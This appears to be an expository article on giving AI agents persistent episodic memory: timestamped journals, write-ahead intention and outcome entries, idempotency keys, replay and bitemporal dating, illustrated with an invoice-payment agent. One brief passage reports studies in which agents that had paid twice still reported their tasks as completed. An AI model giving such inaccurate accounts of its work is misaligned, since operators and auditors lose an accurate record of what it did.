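# Persistent episodic memory in AI agents: keeping, using and auditing a timestamped record of past actions

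## What an episodic record is and why an agent needs one

An AI agent with persistent episodic memory keeps a timestamped record of what it has done and can still consult it after a restart. The word "episodic" comes from psychology, where it refers to a person's memory of particular events in their own past. The agent uses the record to decide what to do next, and people such as operators, auditors and customers with complaints read it to find out what the agent did.

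### How an agent works, and what a restart removes

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes text as input and produces text that continues it. The model works on a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far and anything else relevant to the task. Because the model can only produce text, it needs tools to act, such as functions that send an email, query a database or order a bank transfer. The harness, the software around the model, assembles the text for the context window, calls the model, runs any tool the model's output specifies, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop as an agent interpreting instructions, selecting actions, observing outcomes and updating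 its internal state or memory.

That update has to happen outside the model because language models are "inherently stateless", as the survey puts it, meaning they retain nothing from one call to the next. During a run, the harness compensates by sending the growing history with every call. When the process stops, the intermediate results of the computation and the text in the context window disappear. The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) survive, but they contain nothing about the run. Here, a restart means starting a new run with an empty context window. Only what the harness or the agent had already written to durable storage carries over.

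Suppose an office agent pays invoices and answers suppliers' mail. On Tuesday 3 March 2026 at 16:58 UTC, it submits a payment of 4,800 euros for invoice 1042. Its process stops before the harness has stored any reply from the bank, and an operator restarts it at 08:00 the next day. The invoice is still in the inbox, and the bank may have made the payment, refused it or never received the order. Without a record of Tuesday's submission, the agent would probably treat the invoice as unpaid and submit the payment again. A stored entry showing the submission, its time and the lack of a reply would give the agent a reason to check with the bank first.

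Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on stored state, class payments as external commitments: effects in the world that the agent no longer fully owns once it has made them. This is why forgetting costs more here than in conversation. A chatbot that forgets a remark can ask again, whereas a second transfer of 4,800 euros is a second transfer. (Confusingly, Ding and colleagues use "episodic" for agents that reset after every task and keep nothing. Here an episode is a bounded stretch of an agent's activity, with what happened, when and in what setting, and episodic memory is memory for such stretches.)

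### Three kinds of memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, by Renoult and Rugg, traces how the distinction developed. Episodic memory, as originally defined, stores information about "temporally dated episodes or events" and how they relate in time and space. Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, and later versions of the theory extended it to knowledge of the world in general. In an example from *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025), remembering a trip to Paris uses episodic memory, while remembering that Paris is the capital of France uses semantic memory. A memory about oneself is not necessarily episodic, since people know which city they were born in without recalling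 their birth.

Unlike episodic memory, semantic memory as Tulving conceived it contains no record of how its contents got there. Suppose the office agent has stored a supplier's bank account number as a plain fact. The number may well be right, but without the episode in which the agent learned it, nobody can tell whether it came from a signed contract or from an email that a fraudster sent last week.

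Procedural memory is memory of how to do something, such as riding a bicycle. In an agent, it is a stored workflow or script that the agent can run again. Tulving classed episodic and semantic memory as propositional, meaning that a person can state their contents, which are true or false. A skill can't be stated in this way, and it is judged by whether it works rather than whether it is true.

These kinds of memory are less separate in practice than in theory. Tulving called the episodic and semantic systems parallel and partially overlapping. In agents, a stored fact is usually abstracted from several episodes, as Ding and colleagues note, and a stored skill is distilled from successful ones. An agent that keeps the facts and discards the episodes may work well, but it cannot trace a fact back to the episodes behind it if someone challenges it.

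### What, when and where

Tulving later added conscious experience to his account, so that remembering an episode means reliving it. This definition makes it very hard to say whether anything other than a human being has episodic memory, a problem animal researchers faced long before anyone asked about software. The evidence for conscious recall in people is largely what they report, as Davies and Clayton (2024) point out in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, and there is no accepted non-linguistic marker of consciousness. Animal researchers therefore settled for a behavioural criterion, under which an animal has "episodic-like" memory if it can act on what happened, where it happened and when.

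The best-known demonstration comes from scrub jays, which hide food and return for it later. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) describes the original experiment, which Clayton ran with her colleague Dickinson in the 1990s. Each bird hid either peanuts or wax worms, which jays prefer, in an ice-cube tray. After 120 hours it hid the other food in a second tray. Four hours later it could search both trays, so one food had been hidden for 4 hours and the other for 124. The birds had learned in training that worms are still good after 4 hours but rotten after 124, while peanuts keep. They searched the worm tray when the worms had been hidden for 4 hours, and the peanut tray when the worms had been hidden for 124. The experimenters had emptied both trays before the test, so smell could not have guided the birds. A comparison group had only ever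 found fresh worms, and according to the review *Time in mind*, those birds searched for the worms after either delay.

The "when" matters most, because knowing what is where may be only a habit. A rat can learn to press the left lever for water and the right lever for food, and *Episodic memory in animals?* observes that simple association explains this well enough. The jays, by contrast, had to take the age of a particular hoard into account.

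Davies and Clayton list three conditions, all of which apply to software. The first is content, meaning that the memory must include what happened, where and when. For an agent, "where" means the account, machine or conversation in which it acted, and whether it was using the bank's live system or a test copy. The second is structure, meaning that these parts must form a single representation. A list of payments in one file and a list of times in another, with nothing to link them, would not qualify. The third is flexibility, meaning that the uses of the memory are not fixed in advance.

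The flexibility condition matters because an animal that expects a test can decide beforehand what to do and remember only that decision, not the event itself. Some researchers therefore test their subjects without warning on details that seemed unimportant at the time. The office agent could also store only a decision. If on Tuesday it stores the instruction "check invoice 1042 tomorrow", it will do the right thing on Wednesday, but it won't be able to tell an accountant who asks in June which bank account the money left.

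Davies and Clayton describe the overall evidence that animals meet this standard as mixed, and most studies since the first have tested only content. In the new experiment by Worsfold and colleagues, four of the eleven jays that started completed both tests. The criterion still works as a specification for agents, because a builder can require dated, joined-up, reusable records whether or not jays have them.

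DeChant adopts the criterion for AI agents, reasoning roughly that a system that combines what, when and where has at least the "functional equivalent" of episodic memory. Another reason to prefer the criterion is that animals cannot report their recollections, while language models produce such reports too easily. Their training text is full of people remembering things, so a model can write "I remember paying that invoice" whether or not anything about the payment is stored. Such a report is poor evidence of a record, let alone of an experience, but one can check the record itself.

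### Four records put to the criterion

Suppose the office agent has a saved chat transcript. It preserves the order of the messages, but unless each message carries wall-clock time (the calendar date and time), a reader can't tell whether a night or a month passed between two lines. It may also omit the agent's actions. Ding and colleagues count tool calls and their outputs as part of an agent's episodic trace, along with conversation turns, observations and the timestamps that order them. A transcript containing only the agent's sentence "I have submitted the payment" records just the agent's claim that it did so. With times, tool calls and results added, the transcript becomes an episodic record in the full sense, provided the agent can access it after a restart.

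A list of user preferences is not an episodic record. "The finance manager wants payments over 5,000 euros referred to her" is a useful standing instruction, but it doesn't describe an event. Adding a "last updated" field doesn't change this, because the field records when the entry was edited and omits the occasion on which the manager gave the instruction. Some memory systems store facts and events separately. Huang and colleagues describe a common design with two lists, one of facts, which the agent may insert, update or delete, and one that is a chronological ledger of timestamped events.

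The third case is a debugging log that the harness writes and the agent never reads. It may have the best content of the cases, since it records every call and result, with the time of each to the millisecond. But it isn't the agent's memory, because nothing in it can affect what the agent does next. At 08:00 on Wednesday, the agent pays invoice 1042 again, even though the log contains a record of the first payment. The fix may be small, since giving the agent a tool to search the log would turn it into memory without changing the log itself.

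The last kind of record is a diary, which the agent writes for itself and reads after each restart. It meets the criterion if its entries have dates and settings. Because it is the agent's own account of its actions, it is weaker evidence than a log that the harness wrote while running the tools. It may also lack the entry the agent most needs. If the agent writes up its day at five o'clock and its process dies at 4:58, the diary has no entry for the payment.

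A journal is a durable sequence of entries about what the agent did and observed. The harness adds entries but never changes or removes them. An entry is one item in the journal, such as a tool call or its result. A note is text the agent writes for its own later use, so the diary consists of notes.

### One record, two uses

The log and the diary came out so differently because a record has two jobs. One is to serve as input to the agent's next decision. Psychologists have come to see human episodic memory largely in this light, and DeChant reviews the evidence: patients with damage to the brain regions involved in memory also do badly when asked to imagine future events, and some theories treat remembered episodes as building blocks for plans. The other job is to be evidence for an outsider. Nobody can watch everything that an agent does, and an accurate history of what it did is, as DeChant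 puts it, a prerequisite for explaining why. (His paper is chiefly a warning about the risks of such memory, with four design principles attached.)

The two uses of the record have conflicting requirements. A short, current record is best for making decisions. Huang and colleagues report that excessive or low-quality stored items add noise and make the useful ones harder to find. A record used as evidence should be complete and unaltered, including failures and dead ends. For example, once the bank has confirmed the payment for invoice 1042, the agent mainly needs to remember that it is paid, but an auditor will want the submission at 16:58, the missing reply, the restart, and whatever the agent consulted before it decided not to pay twice.

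An agent sometimes needs the full record rather than a summary. Ding and colleagues warn that condensing a record can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, even when the condensed text still scores well on general tests of recall. For example, "Paid the outstanding supplier invoices on Tuesday" is a fair summary of an afternoon's work, but it lacks the details the agent would need to ask the bank about invoice 1042.

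Ding and colleagues conclude from 435 works that research has favoured accumulating and retrieving stored state over governing it. They add that the typical agent log stores the surface text of events without the source and timestamp that any later audit would need. A builder who uses an off-the-shelf memory system should therefore expect it to help more with the agent's next decision than with an audit.

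### Why a longer context window does not replace the record

In January 2025, DeChant gave three reasons why the harness should not simply give the model its entire history every time, even if context windows keep growing. Those reasons have held up unevenly. He also wrote that very few AI models made any attempt at episodic memory, which is now out of date. Huang and colleagues selected 218 papers on agent memory published between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the steepest growth in the last quarter.

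The first was computation, because an agent that rereads its whole history at every step processes the same text many times. If each step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), then after *n* steps the model has processed *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With 1,000 tokens a step and 1,000 steps, that makes about 500 million tokens processed for a history of one million. Within an unbroken run, however, models avoid much of this work with a key-value cache, which stores the partial results for earlier tokens. The cache takes up memory that grows with the length of the text, and it does not normally outlast the run. The argument from computation is therefore weaker than the formula suggests during a run, but it applies again after a restart, when the model has to process the history from the beginning.

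DeChant's second reason was the length of an agent's history. He had in mind agents that operate for decades, but an agent in an accounts office would outgrow its context window much sooner. Suppose it handles 200 invoices and emails a day at 1,000 tokens each. A window of one million tokens is then full after five working days, and a year of 250 working days produces 50 million tokens. These numbers are illustrative, but a year would fit only if they were at least 50 times too high. Huang and colleagues still describe agents in 2026 as facing more context than a fixed window can hold.

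The third was that models do worse on very long inputs. Ding and colleagues support this with studies from 2023 and 2024, which found that models made poor use of information in the middle of a long text. The models tested have since had several successors, so these studies cannot show how large the effect is in a 2026 system. Anyone whose design depends on the effect should measure it on the model they intend to use.

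Fourth, and most important, the window is working memory that, as Ding and colleagues describe it, vanishes at the end of the call. Even a window of unlimited size and perfect accuracy would be empty at 08:00 on Wednesday. The harness could save the full text of every run and load it back in, and that may be the most sensible design for an agent with a small job. But then the saved text is the stored record, and the long window is a convenient way of reading it. The line about invoice 1042 still has to reach the disk before the process dies.

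## Writing the journal so that the agent can resume after a restart

The line about invoice 1042 helps on Wednesday only if it contains enough for the agent to act on and the harness wrote it early enough on Tuesday. Database engineers solved most of this problem decades ago, but language models add a complication. The same model may give a different answer when it runs again on the same input, so the harness cannot recover a lost decision by rerunning the model.

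### What an entry contains

A usable entry has eight fields:

- an identifier that no other entry shares, even after someone has copied the entries of several agents into one place
- a sequence number, which fixes the order and makes a missing entry visible
- the time of the event and the time of writing, which can differ
- the actor, meaning whoever did the thing: the model, the harness, a person or an outside service
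- the action with its exact arguments, such as the amount and the receiving account
- the result as it arrived, including error messages
- the source of the content, so that a reader can tell the bank's reply from the model's statement about the bank
- links to the earlier entries that this one completes or depends on

People tend to leave out the links. Ding and colleagues argue that an external commitment must remain traceable to the stored state that authorised it. For the payment, that state includes a January entry in which the finance manager asked the agent to refer only payments over 5,000 euros to her.

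For invoice 1042, the journal would contain the entries below. The table omits the identifier, which could be the agent's name followed by the sequence number.

| No. | Written (UTC) | Actor | Action and arguments | Result | Source | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 12 Jan, 09:14:30 | finance manager | asks the agent to refer payments over €5,000 to her | – | her email | – |
| 4102 | 3 Mar, 16:40:12 | supplier | sends invoice 1042 for €4,800 | – | supplier's email | – |
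| 4117 | 3 Mar, 16:57:48 | model | proposes to pay invoice 1042 | – | model output, in full | 212, 4102 |
| 4118 | 3 Mar, 16:58:01 | harness | intention: pay €4,800 to the supplier's account, key pay-1042-1 | none yet | request built from 4117 | 4117 |
| 4119 | 4 Mar, 08:00:02 | harness | starts a new run | context window empty | harness | – |
| 4120 | 4 Mar, 08:00:04 | harness | asks the bank for the status of key pay-1042-1 | executed 3 Mar, 16:58:02 | bank's reply | 4118 |
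| 4121 | 4 Mar, 08:00:05 | harness | outcome of 4118 | paid | bank's reply in 4120 | 4118, 4120 |

The agent records the outcome in a separate entry, so a reader in June can still see that the agent had no confirmation for fifteen hours.

### Intention, action, outcome

For any action that changes something in the outside world, the harness should write one journal entry before acting and one after. It first stores the model's output. Then it writes the intention, which contains the complete request and an idempotency key, a label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request. It sends the request only after the disk confirms that the entry is saved. When the reply arrives, it writes the outcome. A query like the one in entry 4120 changes nothing at the bank, so one entry is enough. Databases call this method write-ahead logging.

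Suppose the process stops after it writes the intention to disk but before it sends the request. The bank has not received the payment request, and the journal ends at entry 4118.

Now suppose it crashes after the bank receives the request but before the harness writes the outcome, as it did on that Tuesday. The supplier has the money, but the journal again ends at entry 4118.

If the process stops after the outcome is recorded, the journal contains both entries and the agent can continue. If the model proposes the same payment again, the harness can return the stored outcome without contacting the bank.

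If the journal records an intention but no outcome, the payment may have gone through or may never have been sent, so the agent has to treat the outcome as unknown. If it assumes failure, it may pay the supplier twice, and if it assumes success, the supplier may never get paid. A crash before the intention reaches the disk is harmless by comparison, since the harness has not sent anything yet.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested what the parts of this scheme contribute by killing an agent runtime at chosen points. The agent's tools changed alerts, tickets and case records in a simulated service, which kept its own count of what had happened. Simpler runtimes that stored no intentions repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials involving a crash or a repeated request. The full version repeated none. Xu then kept the intentions and the keys but removed the step of asking the service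 afterwards. The keys still prevented duplicates, but without that query the runtime could not establish whether the action had taken effect in any of the 100 crashes between action and outcome.

The full runtime handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. Other features, such as cryptographic sealing of the records, may account for part of the slowdown, but the experiment can't show how much. On the Windows test machine, the median operation took about 91 milliseconds longer, which hardly matters for an agent that pays invoices and waits seconds for each model output. The study is a single-author preprint based on 24 constructed cases, so its counts show how one implementation behaves but are weak evidence of how often agents fail in practice.

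Writing the outcome can also fail. When Xu made result storage fail after the action, the runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it does not mark actions complete without evidence. This seems right for payments, though someone must then investigate each case.

### Asking the bank without paying twice

At 08:00, the harness finds entry 4118 without an outcome and queries the bank using the key. If the bank reports that the payment was executed, the harness records that outcome. If the bank has no record of it, the agent cannot safely send a new payment, because the first request may still reach the bank.

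Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking a service's records before resending a request cannot by itself rule out duplicates. Suppose a payment request times out at time *t*₀, then either never takes effect or takes effect after a delay δ. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must resend the request by some time *t*₀ + *T*. The service's records may lag behind events by λ. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, everything the agent can look up before resending is the same in both cases, so it also resends in the second case and the payment happens twice.

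The problem is worst when restarts are quick. After fifteen hours, most requests will have arrived or failed, but a harness that restarts a dead process within two seconds may well query the bank before the first request arrives.

An idempotency key solves this problem if the bank executes at most one payment per key and answers repeat requests with the original result. The harness can then resend the payment under the same key until it gets an answer. If the first request arrives late, the bank won't execute whichever copy arrives second.

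Li tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services such as billing, mail and software deployment. When only the acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still in flight, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. In a further test with four models, offering keys on every service cut the duplication rate for in-flight requests from 61% to 9%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

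Li's agents still had their context windows when they retried, but a restarted agent has lost its window, so it can reuse the key only if the harness stored it before the first attempt. Xu's runtime computes the key from the action's identifier and a digest of the request's contents. If the restarted model rewrote the payment request and worded the reference line differently, the digest and the key would change, and the bank would treat the request as a new payment. The harness should therefore resend the request stored in entry 4118 instead of having the model write another.

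Some services accept no keys. With these, waiting before checking works if the provider guarantees a maximum processing time. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking got the action done exactly once in 99% of Li's episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84%. Otherwise the agent can ask a person. The strongest models did this in 87% of the episodes in which a service gave them no way to check. They duplicated 13% of those actions, compared with about 30% of comparable actions they could check. An early check that finds nothing is apparently worse than no check, because the agent trusts the result and repeats the action.

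*Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that, by default, does not automatically repeat an action whose outcome is unknown until a check has supplied enough evidence.

### Replay, checkpoints and stored model outputs

After the harness has settled the open payment, the agent still has to get back to where it was. Event-sourced systems store the events and compute the current state from them. The state after entry *n* is *s*ₙ = *f*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is the entry and *f* is a fixed function. For the office agent, the state could be a list of invoices. An intention changes invoice 1042 from "open" to "unknown", and an outcome changes it to "paid" or back to "open". In a process called replay, the system starts from the initial state and applies *f* to each entry in turn, which gives the same result every time.

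Replaying a year of journal entries takes a while, so systems that restore their state this way occasionally save a checkpoint of the complete state. If the last checkpoint was saved after entry 4,000, the harness only has to apply the entries from 4,001 onwards. The system can recompute a lost checkpoint from the journal, which takes some time, but it cannot recover a lost entry.

The method takes little time compared with running a language model. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), on a toolkit for coding agents, reports that its append-only log stores an event in under a millisecond and that recovery from a crash takes less than 20 milliseconds. In *ESAA* (2026), replay reproduced the stored state of two software projects, which had 49 and 86 events. This confirms that the mechanism works, but the projects were too small to show much about how it scales.

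Replaying the log restores only the agent's own state. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that numbers every record, timestamps it to the millisecond and, if killed at any point, can repair the damage the next time it reads the log. The paper also states the limit of this recovery: "What this recovers is the conversation." The bank's ledger is stored elsewhere, so the harness still needs the query and the key for that.

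Durable-execution engines, which companies use to run long business processes, recover from a crash by running the program again from the beginning. When the program reaches a step whose result is already in the history, the engine supplies the stored result and skips the step. This works as long as the program is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same steps when given the same inputs. *Agent libOS* cites a proof that this kind of replay is faithful in one such system, Durable Functions, but the proof covers only deterministic programs.

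Language models do not meet that condition. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that running a task again samples a different output and may repeat the effects of its tool calls. In Li's data, when an agent faced the same simulated timeout in two independent runs, its first action afterwards matched in 82% of pairs. If the office agent's model proposed a payment on Tuesday but proposes answering the supplier's email during replay, the next stored result no longer fits the step that the program has reached.

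Storing the model's outputs along with the tool results lets the agent replay its journal without calling the model again. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes this, and *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that does it. An auditor asking why the agent paid an invoice in March also needs the stored output, because a regenerated one would show what the model does now, and the provider may have replaced the model since. If the process dies before the model finishes an output, little is lost as long as the harness runs tools only on outputs it has already stored.

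*Tracking State Footprints* also suggests a looser approach, in which a fresh agent receives the record and the partial effects and works out how to continue. This approach is untested, but agents that read their own memory files after a restart already do something similar.

### Harness journals, agents' notes and layered stores

A journal written by the harness preserves every output, call and result up to the last write, whether or not the model treated it as important. The OpenHands toolkit sends some events to the model and keeps others only for internal bookkeeping, so a single log can support both the agent's next decision and a later investigation. When the toolkit condenses a long history, it logs the condensation as another event and keeps the original events.

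Such a journal contains no conclusions, however. If the agent fails three times to log in to a supplier's portal, the journal records the three error messages but not the agent's conclusion that the portal closes at six, so the agent must work that out again after a restart. The journal also contains only what the harness's developers chose to record.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own machine, relies on notes instead. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied it alongside three similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. All four keep their memory in text files that survive a restart, with long-term lessons separate from the day's insights. Pirch and colleagues class session history, tool outputs and logs as ephemeral state, which the agent can run without and the system can delete when a run ends.

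In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested notes under regular restarts. They gave coding assistants such as Claude Code control of a body on a simulated island for 30 hours. These assistants summarise their conversation when it grows too long, but after a few hours the summaries were not enough, and the agents often fell into idle loops. The researchers therefore reset both the session and the island every hour.

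Only the agent's files carried over after a reset. One contained episodes, each with a timestamp, a one-sentence summary and a short paragraph of detail, and another contained knowledge and techniques. The harness loaded the whole knowledge file into the prompt but only the timestamps and summaries of the episodes, so the agent had to open the episode file to read the detailed paragraphs.

The files carried skills across restarts. Agents with 30 hours of notes put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point in an hour, while agents with blank files averaged 3.5. When the researchers erased every mention of one technique from an agent's files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. They erased it from both files at once, so the experiment cannot show how much the episodes contributed. The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had noted that placing blocks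 was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed that claim.

Two features of this set-up would cause trouble in an accounts office. The harness prompted the agent to update its files five minutes before each reset, but a crash happens without warning. The instructions for the episode file also required agents to write only after something had happened, never to record plans, and to skip specific coordinates. These rules suit a readable diary, but they exclude the intention entry, and an office agent that followed them might well leave out the account number.

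Notes can also be wrong about what the agent did. In Li's experiments, agents that had duplicated an action reported the task as completed in 90% of cases, and a note based on such a report would list one payment when the bank had recorded two. Cloos and colleagues also had their simulator's own recording of what happened on the island, which stored a full checkpoint every 60 clock ticks and the changes in between.

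*MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores every message in a database with its producer, time and session, and derives summaries and a user profile from these messages. The messages and the profile both survive a restart. If the profile turns out to be wrong, the system can derive it again from the stored messages.

Other memory products keep less of the original conversation. Mem0 stores facts that a model extracts from it, while Zep builds a graph of facts and how they change over time. Wang and colleagues, who develop the competing product MemMachine, rate both as only partly preserving the original. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, they report scores of 0.87 for MemMachine and 0.67 for Mem0, and in a separate comparison MemMachine used 78% fewer input tokens. These are the developers' own figures, and they took some competitors'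 scores from published reports.

They also cite a higher score for Mastra, which compresses the conversation into a dated log of observations and no longer has access to the original messages. It scored 94.87% on the LongMemEval benchmark, while MemMachine's best result was 93.0%. An agent can evidently answer such questions well without the raw record. The case for keeping that record is that it allows audit and repair, which neither benchmark measures.

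MemMachine is also built around messages, not actions. Its only field for a tool call's arguments or result is free-form metadata, so a builder would have to add intentions and outcomes.

For the office agent, the bottom layer should therefore be a journal that the harness writes, since neither a diary nor a message store would reliably contain entry 4118. The agent's notes can sit on top of it. At 08:00 the harness would load the latest checkpoint, apply the entries since then and list every intention that has no recorded outcome. On that Wednesday it would find one, and it would check its outcome with the bank before letting the model propose anything new.

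## Dating entries and reasoning about elapsed time

The harness can calculate that entry 4118 is fifteen hours old only because it recorded the time with the entry. The age hardly mattered in that case, since the agent had to ask the bank anyway. For other stored facts, age determines whether the agent may use them, and one timestamp per entry is not enough.

### Three dates for one fact

Suppose the supplier behind invoice 1042 confirms its bank account to the agent on 11 March 2026. The supplier moves to another bank on 20 March. On 23 March the agent pays invoice 1107, for 3,900 euros, into the old account, and it only learns of the move on 25 March. In June an accountant asks whether the agent ignored a change it knew about.

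To answer her, the record must separate the time of the change from the time the agent learned of it. Database engineers call these valid time and transaction time. In the system that *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes, each is an interval whose end stays empty while the interval is open. Whoever stores the fact supplies the valid time, and the database sets the transaction time itself. An update closes the old version and adds a new one, so nothing disappears. For the supplier, such a store would contain three versions:

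| Account | True in the world | Held as current in the record |
|---|---|---|
| old | from 11 March, no end known | 11 to 25 March |
| old | 11 to 20 March | from 25 March |
| new | from 20 March | from 25 March |

*TGMS* (2026), a paper on a similar database, writes *G*(*t*, *tt*) for the versions whose valid time includes *t* and whose transaction time includes *tt*. Here *G*(23 March, 23 March) gives the old account, which shows that the agent paid the account in its record at the time. *G*(23 March, today) gives the new one, which shows that the money went to the wrong account. A store with a single date per fact can't give the accountant both answers.

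*TGMS* also has separate operations for recording a change in the world and correcting an error in the record. If the supplier moves banks, the old account number remains correct for the period when it was in use. If the agent copied a digit wrongly on 11 March, the number was never correct, and the database keeps the faulty version as evidence of the error. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that with only one date, both cases look like a change in the agent's belief. An auditor would want to treat them differently, because only the second involves a mistake by the agent.

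Some systems store several dates but use the wrong one. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes an agent memory that records event time and storage time separately, but when a new fact replaces an old one, it uses the new fact's storage time as the end of the old fact's validity. In the example, the old account would appear valid until 25 March, so the misdirected payment would look correct.

The agent may rely on the fact until the third date. On 11 March nobody knows that the account will close on the 20th, so the record can't contain the date when the fact actually stops being true. The builder instead has to set a policy for choosing a recheck date, which may differ between a bank account and a postal address. A deadline is different from a recheck date, and *Time and Space* (2026) stores it as a fourth, optional time, the "decision window" within which the user must act.

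All these dates should be absolute. If the supplier writes on 25 March that its new account has been open "since last Friday", a reader in June can't tell the date from that phrase alone. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, describes a system called TReMu that records the date of a conversation separately from the inferred date of an event mentioned in it. TReMu's model writes short Python programs to do the date arithmetic.

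### Time zones and unreliable clocks

A journal should store times in UTC, because local times can be ambiguous. When clocks in Berlin go back on 25 October 2026, 02:30 happens twice. *ElephantBroker* stores times as milliseconds since the start of 1970, so entries from different time zones sort correctly. But a payment at 23:30 UTC on 31 March falls on 1 April in Berlin, and so in a different accounting quarter. Where the local date matters, the entry should also include the name of the time zone.

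A missing time can turn into a zero, which means 1 January 1970 in Unix time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents manage their own running time, reports a related fault. In one set of programming tasks, the benchmark's software gave every submitted file that date. Many of the agents had used a packaging tool that rejects files dated before 1980, so 14 of 47 submissions failed to build and scored zero until the researchers regraded them with a later date. A harness should refuse to write an implausible date, since any rule about age would treat a fact dated 1970 as more than fifty years old.

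Clocks can also jump when the operating system corrects them against a time server. If the clock moves backwards, subtracting two recorded times can give a negative duration. For durations within a run, the harness should use a monotonic clock, which only runs forwards. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed their agents this way, with the timer outside the agent's container, where the agent could neither see nor change it. But a monotonic clock counts from an arbitrary point, usually the last time the machine started, so the harness has to use wall-clock time for durations that span a reboot.

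Clocks on different machines disagree too. The bank reported executing the payment for invoice 1042 at 16:58:02, one second after the harness wrote its intention. If the harness's clock had been three seconds fast, the intention would carry the time 16:58:04, and the bank would seem to have paid before anyone asked it to. The sequence numbers and links still show the true order, because entry 4120 contains the bank's answer to a question about entry 4118. The harness should keep both times and note whose clock each came from. (Showing an outsider that the clock was right takes a trusted timestamp from an outside service.)

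Sequence numbers also settle the order of entries written in the same millisecond. *MemTxn* (2026) breaks such ties between stored facts by source order and then by an identifier. When facts conflict, its resolver picks the latest, and the paper limits this rule to applications that define the latest value as the right one. The rule would be dangerous for bank details, because a fraudster's email announcing a new account will usually be the latest.

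### Twelve days later: should the agent check again?

On Monday 23 March, an agent is processing invoice 1107 from a supplier whose account it verified twelve days ago. The supplier has changed banks, but nobody in the office knows. Let *p* be the chance that the account has changed since the agent verified it, *L* the loss if it has, and *c* the cost of checking. On average, checking is worthwhile if *pL* > *c*.

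If suppliers change banks at random, about once every five years, the probability that a supplier has changed banks after *d* days is *p* = 1 − e^(−*d*/1825), which is 0.66% after twelve days. If a misdirected payment is lost entirely, the expected loss on 3,900 euros is about 26 euros. Writing to the contact named in the contract might cost 5 euros in staff time, so the agent should check. For a payment of this size, it should check again whenever its last check is more than about two days old. For an invoice of 80 euros, the expected loss after twelve days is about 50 cents, so the agent can pay without checking.

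These numbers are invented, and a bank may well return a payment sent to a closed account, which would lower *L*. The calculation still shows that a twelve-day-old entry can be safe to use for one payment and too old for another.

What has happened since the check also matters more than its age. If an email arrived on 18 March asking the agent to change the account, the agent should verify the account at once, whatever the formula gives, using the contact from the contract rather than the one in the email. If the supplier confirms the existing account, the harness should write a new entry even though the fact hasn't changed, because the age now counts from that confirmation.

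The agent may also decide on Monday and schedule the payment for Friday. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) studies this gap and judges a decision when it is carried out. In its scheme, a new fact must reach every open decision that depends on it. When the system makes a decision, it also records what kind of news to watch for. For a scheduled payment, that would be any message about the supplier's account.

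### What models do with a timestamp: the TicToc study

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model that is shown dates can judge whether an earlier result is still usable. Its dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios. The information changes slowly in 29 of them (airline baggage rules, for example), at a moderate pace in 25 (hotel rooms), and within seconds or minutes in 22 (share prices). In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool, some time passes, and the user asks something that the earlier result could answer. The agent can answer from that result or call the tool again.

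The researchers wrote four example conversations per scenario and had GPT-4o generate more. After automatic filtering and human inspection, 1,864 conversations remained. Each came in three versions that differed only in the gap before the last question. The gaps averaged three minutes, three days and three months in slow scenarios, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast ones.

At least five people rated each of the resulting 5,592 samples on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). The researchers kept the 3,016 samples whose average was below 0.5 or above 2.5, so the models were tested only on clear cases. Almost half the samples were dropped because people were unsure or disagreed, and the twelve-day-old bank details may well have been among them. The paper swaps the scale's two labels at one point, so it is unclear which class has 1,112 samples and which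 has 1,904.

The main measure is the normalised alignment rate, the average of a model's accuracy on the two classes:

NAR = ½ · (needed calls made / all needed calls + needless calls avoided / all needless calls)

A model that makes 70 of 100 needed calls and avoids 55 of 100 needless ones scores ½ · (0.70 + 0.55) = 62.5%. A model that always calls the tool makes every needed call but avoids no needless ones, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The two classes count equally, so the uncertainty about their sizes does not affect the score.

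Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Without timestamps, the best scored just above 55%. With the date and time at the start of every message, some improved, but none exceeded 65%. Most models called tools more often, whether or not the call was needed. Suppose a model goes from calling a tool in 50% of the cases that need it and 40% of those that don't to 70% and 60%. It looks more careful, but its score stays at 55%.

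In a further test, the researchers wrote the elapsed time next to the timestamp, for example that two minutes had passed. Most models did no better, and the few that improved gained at most 1 to 4%, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain the models' poor results.

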